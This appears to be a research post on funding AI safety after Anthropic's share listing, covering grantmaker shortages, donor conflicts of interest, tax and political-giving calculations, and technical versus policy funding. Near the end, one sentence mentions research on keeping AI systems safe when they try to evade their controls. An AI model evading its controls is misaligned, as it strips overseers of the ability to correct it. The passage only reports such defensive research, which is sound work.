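| $5 billion | 14% | 167 | 50 |
| $10 billion | 27% | 333 | 100 |

The field had perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers in early 2026. If it started with 45 and grew by 30% a year, close to the recent growth rate of Coefficient's programme staff, it would take about two years to add 33 grantmakers, almost six to add 167, and about eight to add 333. At $100 million per grantmaker, the $5 billion case would take a little under three years and the $10 billion case about four and a half.

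The smallest case therefore looks manageable with ordinary hiring. The other two need a different way of working, and $100 million per grantmaker is harder to manage than it looks. A grantmaker giving $2 million grants would have to make 50 a year, with about 32 working hours for each, including renewals. With $20 million grants, the number falls to five a year, but giving away $5 billion would take 250 such grants, and the 2025 survey of the field found only 113 active organisations, some of them companies and government bodies. More grantmakers would ease this shortage of organisations only if many of them spent their time starting new ones.

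Some of the donors could help evaluate grants themselves. If 100 Anthropic employees each spent a fifth of their working time on it, they would provide as much labour as 20 full-time grantmakers, and many would understand technical research better than a generalist grantmaker does. But they would also be deciding which outside groups get money to examine their employer.

### Compared with 2021

The surplus Benjamin Todd described in 2021 depended on two donors, Good Ventures and the founders of FTX, who held 85% of the money. The new wealth has more owners. If one of Anthropic's seven founders withdrew, the pledge would shrink by about $16 billion on average, but the other six could still give. Thousands of employees will also make their own decisions about giving, so a project that one donor dislikes has a better chance of getting money from another.

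The stock is also easier to sell than the FTX founders' stakes in a private company were. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, slightly more than the Public Benefit Fund holds. At $83 a share, all the Anthropic stock in the first table amounts to about 3 billion shares. Selling a tenth of that in a year would mean selling about 1.2 million shares each trading day, which the market could probably absorb. Anthropic also has a large business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

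The new money, at least, depends more on a single industry than the 2021 total did. About half of that total was Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, which came mostly from Facebook and did not disappear when FTX collapsed. Everything in the first table now comes from two AI companies, whose shares could easily fall together. Five Anthropic employees who support the same laboratory count as five donors, but a fall in AI stocks would make all five poorer and reduce the company's matching donations too.

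In its first days of trading, Anthropic's share price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 by that Friday. By Faisal's figures, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches lost $12 billion in value as the price fell from about $95 to $87.64 at the following Monday's close. That is about twelve times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the share price limits the total of Anthropic's giving. If both companies' shares fell by 80%, the loss Todd had thought possible for FTX, Ransohoff's $37 billion would become $7.4 billion.

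Even that would be a lot of money compared with what AI safety has now. Having donors who grow richer as AI companies succeed is also useful, because the field may need money most if AI advances quickly. But an accident or a market crash could cut the companies' value just when outside groups have more to investigate.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

A group that tests Anthropic's models may soon get most of its budget from people who own Anthropic shares. Even if no donor threatens the group, its director may soften a report before a grant renewal or choose a subject that is less awkward for the donors. Policy groups have an even plainer conflict of interest, because a new safety law that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would also reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. A donor could therefore sincerely believe that defeating the law was good for charity.

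Part of this conflict is old, because people with a stake in Anthropic have long paid for much of AI safety. Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn all invested early in the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic's shares rise.

The risk of a conflict of interest depends on how close the company is to the funding decision. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so a group that took their money to audit those companies would have a direct conflict. An employee who gives personally has less power over the group, and a pooled fund with its own grantmakers further separates the donor from the group.

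Smith raised a version of this worry with Berger, mentioning an impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely was not, and that it did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also described Anthropic's donors as just a bunch of individuals. That is a fair answer to the fear that one office will direct all the money, but these individuals still have the same employer, and their wealth depends on the same share price.

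His stronger argument was that outside groups like Redwood Research would not exist without philanthropy, that governments move slowly, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse the Hugging Face breach, so a group funded by philanthropy can get to investigate a company's worst incident. But Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient, and if Coefficient comes to depend on donations from Anthropic's staff, OpenAI could dismiss a harsh finding as a rival's work. The Trump White House has also attacked effective altruism, to which some of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties, so some Republican offices may be less willing to trust groups that take the money.

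Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and saw an important role for midsize donors. For AI safety groups, those donors would have to include people whose wealth comes from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Reserves can also help, since a group that spends $10 million a year and gets $4 million of it from Anthropic's staff could lose that $4 million and maintain its spending for 18 months if it had $6 million saved.

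Advocacy groups may be unlikely to become dependent on these donations. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and donor-advised funds generally can't support 501(c)(4) organisations. The groups that press hardest for laws the companies dislike will mostly need donors who sell their shares, pay the tax and give cash.

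## What an extra dollar is worth to technical alignment and to policy work

A donor with $1 million might give it to a technical laboratory, a policy group or a fund that supports both. How much good the money does depends on the project, whether anyone has time to evaluate it, and who the donor is. A simple model can combine the first two factors by treating money and grantmakers' hours as separate budgets.

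### Money and hours in one model

Suppose a possible grant would produce *v* units of good, cost *c* million dollars and take *h* hours of staff time. Let λ be the extra good the funder could do with another $1 million, and μ the extra good it could do with another hour. The funder should make the grant if:

v > λc + μh

The right-hand side is the good that the same money and staff hours would have done in other grants. If staff have spare time, μ is zero and only the good per dollar matters, as with an ordinary funding bar. If the money would otherwise go unspent, λ is close to zero and the good per hour matters most.

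The table shows three invented grants.

| Grant | Cost | Hours | Good | Good per $1 million | Good per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a technical laboratory | $10 million | 50 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| New policy group | $0.5 million | 60 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Small research stipend | $0.1 million | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |

When money is scarce, λ might be 12 and μ zero. The renewal then has to produce more than 120 units, and it fails. The policy group needs 6 and the stipend 1.2, and both pass. When staff hours are scarce, λ might be 1 and μ 0.3. The same renewal, policy group and stipend then need 25, 18.5 and 3.1 units, and only the renewal passes. The policy group would also pass if the staff could judge it in 48 hours.

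The research stipend also fails, so a shortage of grantmakers' time hurts small and new projects in both technical alignment and policy. It probably hurts policy more, because policy grants usually take longer to judge.

The second case is extreme because it values an hour at up to $300,000. In 2021 Benjamin Todd would often have preferred one more grantmaker or founder to a donor giving $10 million a year, which works out at $6,250 an hour over 1,600 working hours. If staff time is included at that rate, the renewal produces 9.7 units per $1 million of total cost, the stipend 12 and the policy group 17. The renewal overtakes the policy group only if staff shortages are severe enough to make an hour worth more than about $19,000, or $30 million a year. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, but without the hire that money would only be delayed.

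Grantmakers can also use their time to add projects to the list. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but noted that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer. If that search goes well, an hour of grantmaker time is worth more than the model's estimate when it includes only time spent judging existing proposals.

### Open Philanthropy's rule about time

Under Open Philanthropy's 2023 funding bar, grants in tier 4 or better passed automatically, but Karnofsky told staff to fund tier 5 grants only if, among other conditions, the investigation would not take a huge amount of time.

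Suppose λ is 12 units per $1 million, μ is 0.05 units per hour, and a tier 5 grant of $1 million would produce 13 units. Subtracting 12 for the money leaves one unit, enough to justify 20 hours of work. A tier 4 grant of the same size that would produce 18 units could justify 120 hours. Karnofsky also warned staff against implying that tier 5 grantees would keep their funding for years, because λ might rise.

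Staff sorted grants into tiers by imagining that they could make only one of any two. Someone facing that choice is in effect short of time rather than money, and should choose a $10 million renewal over a stipend. Karnofsky at first defended that preference because the money saved by choosing a tiny grant would probably do much less good elsewhere. After talking to a colleague, he decided that good per dollar was the better measure. That seems right for early 2023, when money was scarce, but his original answer is closer for a funder with plenty of money and too few staff.

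Lack of time also limited how well Open Philanthropy could estimate *v*. Karnofsky thought that estimates good enough to act on would take far more work than anyone had put in, and he preferred to spend that time finding and evaluating grants.

### Grants that can grow

The example so far treats each grant as all or nothing. In practice, a grantee usually does less with each additional million. Suppose the laboratory's first $1 million produces 14.5 units and each further million produces one unit less than the one before, so that $10 million still produces 100. If λ is 12, the funder should give $3 million, because a fourth million would produce only 11.5 units. If λ is 1, the funder should give $14 million, although the last four million add only 12 units in total.

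Increasing a grant to a familiar laboratory takes little extra staff time, so a funder with too few staff is likely to spend an extra million dollars on a grantee it already knows. How much good that does depends on how quickly the grantee runs out of useful things to buy. A laboratory can often use the money for more compute, but a policy adviser can't buy more trust from officials. Such a funder will probably put more of its extra money into technical work than policy work, even if a new policy group would do more good per dollar.

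The very large grants to Redwood Research and Resolution in 2026 fit this pattern, though Coefficient Giving also had other reasons for making them. Evidence from counting its grants is inconclusive. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* found 158 grants for 2025 in Coefficient's online database, of which only three appeared to be for policy. A reader named five more policy grants above $1 million, including one to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The author replied that searching for the word "policy" had not been a reliable method.

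### Why another donor's dollar can do more

Coefficient Giving told outside donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that it could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, partly because Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. The source of the money also matters more in policy than in most causes. A right-of-centre group has more influence if its funders are recognisably right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European money. The value *v* of a policy grant therefore depends partly on who funds it.

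Many groups also want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their budget, so each outside dollar lets them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar does *v* units of good at the group and one unit at Good Ventures' next-best option. The outside dollar is then worth:

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' next-best option, the match adds nothing. If it is 1.5 times as good, the outside dollar is worth 2, and if it is three times as good, 5. Modest differences between groups could produce Coefficient's whole range, provided its staff have time to approve the matching money.

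Coefficient did not publish its calculation, and it was inviting donors to use its advice. It also argued that AI safety as a whole was underfunded, but that would make Good Ventures' own dollars more valuable too, so it can't explain the difference. The ratio may have changed since then. Good Ventures has sharply increased its giving, which should lower the value of its marginal dollar, while new donors from Anthropic could soon fill some of the gaps it leaves.

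Outside money can also be worth more in technical work. Coefficient admitted it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of that research in the meantime. The funding gap presumably shrank in 2025, when Coefficient more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building.

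### Donors who already know the project

The hours in the model are the funder's, and a donor who has worked with the founders of the new policy group may need very little extra time to judge it. In the case where the funder's hours are scarce, giving $500,000 to the funder does 0.5 units of good, while giving it directly to the group does 15. If half of such direct gifts achieved nothing, the average would still be 7.5.

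The calculation changes if a mistaken gift can do harm. If the direct gift has a 60% chance of producing 15 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing 30 units of harm, it does 3 units of harm on average. The donor then needs to know that the founders are capable and also have good reason to think their policy would help.

Most donors don't have such knowledge about political groups. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), the donor who preferred policy work in 2024 didn't trust any grantmaker enough to hand over the decision, but also felt unqualified to evaluate policy organisations. After a month of looking at 501(c)(4) groups and congressional campaigns, the donor still had too many open questions to take a position on any of them. Most of the donor's charitable money was also in a donor-advised fund, which could not give to political groups.

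### What tax does to the choice

Some donors can give their money to any kind of group. Eevee (2025) argued in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that they should generally fill funding gaps at 501(c)(4) groups, because large foundations can more easily support ordinary charities. *If you want us to win* suggests that donors work out what a charitable gift would have cost them after tax and give that amount to a 501(c)(4) group instead.

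Since the start of 2026, American donors have had no federal deduction for gifts up to 0.5% of their income. Above that, top earners save at most 35 cents per dollar. For a cash gift of *X* dollars to a charity, the cost to a top earner is:

X − 0.35 × (X − 0.005 × income)

The table compares this with the cost of giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) group, ignoring state taxes. The last row assumes the donor paid almost nothing for the shares and would owe 24% capital gains tax on selling them.

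| Gift | Donor's income | Cost if given to a charity | Cost if given to a 501(c)(4) | How many times as much good the 501(c)(4) must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 in cash | $3 million | $15,000 | $15,000 | 1.0 |
| $50,000 in cash | $3 million | $37,750 | $50,000 | 1.3 |
| $1 million in cash | $5 million | $658,750 | $1 million | 1.5 |
| $1 million in shares | $5 million | $418,750 | $760,000 | 1.8 |

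Donors can avoid capital gains tax by giving shares directly to a 501(c)(4) group, but not by giving them to a campaign, according to a correction in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. So tax hardly matters for an Anthropic employee's small cash gift, but it is an obstacle to a large gift of shares.

Whether 501(c)(4) groups do enough extra good to make up for this depends on how short of money they are. *If you want us to win* contrasts the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with the more than $105 million spent by 11 large technology companies. This exaggerates the gap, because those companies also lobby on many issues besides AI, and the $310,000 is less than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone recommended for the group that year. The essay also mentions a $20 million gift from Anthropic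 to Public First Action, another group that lobbies for AI safety laws.

A reader said that advocacy charities, such as Palisade and PauseAI US, are also short of money because most big funders dislike advocacy about the worst AI risks. If that is right, tax law explains only part of the shortage, and donors can still help with money that must go to charities.

### An estimate for one candidate

Unrestricted money can also go to election campaigns. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, replied to Eevee that some gifts to politicians and political action committees looked five times as good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He did not show how he reached that figure, but a few weeks later Eric Neyman published a full calculation for one candidate in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Bores, a New York legislator, had sponsored a state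 law on AI safety and was running for Congress.

Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes. If every $300 of advertising gained the campaign a vote, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000, so each percentage point of winning probability would cost $187,500. Neyman thought money on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements. That reduces the cost to $75,000 a point. A 10% allowance for opponents spending more in response raises it to about $83,000, close to Neyman's figure of $85,000.

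At that rate, a whole victory costs $8.5 million. To value it, Neyman estimated how much the election of Bores would reduce existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers some comparable permanent disaster. He guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change this risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result, because Bores might later reach a more powerful office:

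5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

That is one chance in 5,000. Funders sometimes use basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The victory is worth two basis points, at $4.25 million each.

### A price for technical research

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) gives a comparable figure for technical research. It was published in July, but NunoSempere did the work a few years earlier. He divided the AI safety community's total cost by the risk it had removed. If 1,000 people had each cost $100,000 a year for five years, the total would be $500 million. If together they had reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, each basis point of reduction would have cost $25 million.

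NunoSempere used wide ranges for all of these inputs. The community might have reduced the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points and might have 300 to 10,000 members. The cost of a basis point then ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. But a donor who wants the largest average reduction in risk should average the reduction per dollar instead. That average is about 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. This is lower than the median cost because the average gives more weight to the chance that the field has achieved a great deal.

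The table shows what happens to Neyman's estimate when a few of his assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Neyman's own figures | $4.25 million |
| A point of winning probability costs $170,000, the upper end of his likely range | $8.5 million |
| Bores never reaches a higher office | $8.5 million |
| Both of these | $17 million |
| Bores makes Congress 0.5% better instead of 2% | $17 million |

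The campaign gift beats the average for technical research by a factor of 1.7 on Neyman's own figures. Each change in the table reverses that result, though the campaign gift always stays cheaper than the technical median. Nobody can say whether one member would make Congress 2% or 0.5% better, so these numbers don't show that either kind of giving is better.

NunoSempere chose technical research as a benchmark because it could absorb more money and seemed unlikely to do harm. He did not mean to show that it was the best use of money, and he disagreed with the Long-Term Future Fund's emphasis on it. He also warned that a new billionaire might fund all the plausible research, which would make the benchmark useless.

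Another of his thresholds, which depends on how much money funders have, is about $5.4 million per basis point of risk removed. Funders should eagerly accept any project at or below that price, because at that price they could remove the whole risk by spending everything they have. He assumed that they had $3–15 billion and faced a risk of 7–30%. If they had $38 billion, about a tenth of the charitable wealth now tied to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the risk were 18%, the threshold would be about $21 million. Much more expensive projects would then deserve grants, as long as there were enough of them.

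### What the elections showed about political money

Bores lost the primary. Leicht's *The Flood* puts spending on the race at $19 million, with heavy spending by both Public First, a network that supports AI safety candidates, and Leading the Future, an industry-backed group. Neyman had given Bores only a 20% chance, so one defeat does little to refute the estimate of $187,500 per percentage point. But at that rate, $19 million would have bought 101 percentage points. The estimate could apply only to small, early gifts, and the 10% allowance for opponents now looks too low.

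Campaigns can't absorb much money through small, early gifts either. American law limits a donor to $3,500 per candidate for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Transformer counted 302 campaign gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth just over $880,000. Campaigns can spend such gifts as they like, including on their own staff, so the money is probably more useful than money spent on an outside group's advertising. But even 1,000 donors giving the maximum to ten candidates each would use only $70 million.

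The gifts can also hurt donors' careers, which the model leaves out. Campaign donations are public, and Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants because of them. He advised most AI policy researchers with no recent record of giving to Democrats against making a small donation of, say, $250, since the harm to their careers would outweigh the help to the campaign.

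Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the general election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

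Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but they also weaken an argument for political giving by donors on its own side. *If you want us to win* had cited Meta's $65 million for super PACs as a pretty good sign that such giving works. Voters' opposition to data centres also helped to shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The industry's candidates might have lost by more without the money, but the results give safety donors no reason to expect that matching the industry's spending would win races.

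### Whether neglect favours policy

The most common argument for policy giving is that an extra dollar does more good where there is less funding, which doesn't depend on any one election. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* holds that policy and advocacy receive much less money than technical research. In a passage about animals, it suggests that the value of an extra dollar may be inversely proportional to what a cause already gets. By that rule, if technical work received $900 million, policy received $100 million and both mattered equally, an extra dollar would do nine times as much good in policy.

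Counting grantmakers' staff time reduces this advantage. In the invented example, funding the policy group takes 120 hours per $1 million, and funding the laboratory takes only five. If an hour is worth $6,250, the ninefold advantage falls to about fivefold, and at $100,000 an hour it disappears. If every advocacy dollar also provoked opponents to spend 50 cents just as effectively, that would halve any remaining advantage. The argument therefore holds under a moderate shortage of grantmakers but not an extreme one. It is strongest for donors who can judge policy groups themselves.

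The argument also depends on policy groups being able to use the extra money about as well as technical groups. Leicht doubts this for political spending. He thinks money helps most with finding a message that suits a particular kind of politician and persuading a few of them to adopt it. After that, more money mostly goes into expensive election fights, where opponents can cancel out its effect for a fraction of the cost. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and a new one needs experienced staff and time to earn a reputation. Leicht therefore wants future donors to announce early which policies they would support, so that a wider range of groups can form before the money arrives.

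Donors can also work against one another. In mid-2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft law that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the largest AI safety advocacy groups, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and wished that some safety money had supported it. If different donors had paid for advertisements on opposing sides, their gifts might have cancelled out, which rarely happens when donors fund two laboratories studying different alignment methods.

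### Whether safety methods get used

*If you want us to win* also argues that technical research helps only if companies use it, and that they may not unless the law requires them to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers develop a good safety method in time and a 20% chance that companies would adopt it. The chance of both is 6%. Raising the chance of adoption by ten percentage points brings it to 9%, while raising the chance of a good method by ten points brings it only to 8%. If the two starting chances were swapped, research would be the better investment. The argument therefore supports policy only for a donor who thinks adoption is less likely than a good method, or that it costs less to make more likely.

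*Where I Am Donating in 2025* is so pessimistic about alignment research that whether anyone adopts it hardly matters. It supports a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves such AI safe. It says a ban is unlikely, but calls advocating one the "least-bad plan". The case for advocacy holds even if every technical project fails, but it is much weaker if researchers have a reasonable chance of success or if campaigning has almost no chance of producing a ban.

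The case for funding technical work has also grown stronger. Coefficient Giving argues that more capable AI has given safety researchers better tools and drawn more qualified people into the field. It also points out that the British government's AI Security Institute now pursues the kind of research Redwood pioneered on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to evade their controls. Neyman thought billionaires had already paid for much of the best technical work. That objection would have been weak in 2024, because Coefficient found so many projects to fund the following year. It is stronger after a year in which Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion, but it applies mainly to established laboratories. A promising student may still have nobody to pay a $100,000 stipend.

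Some grants raise both chances. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 related to government testing of AI models, arguing that regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but not yet the means to test for the right risks. Testing achieves little unless someone knows how to run the tests and the law keeps companies from ignoring them.
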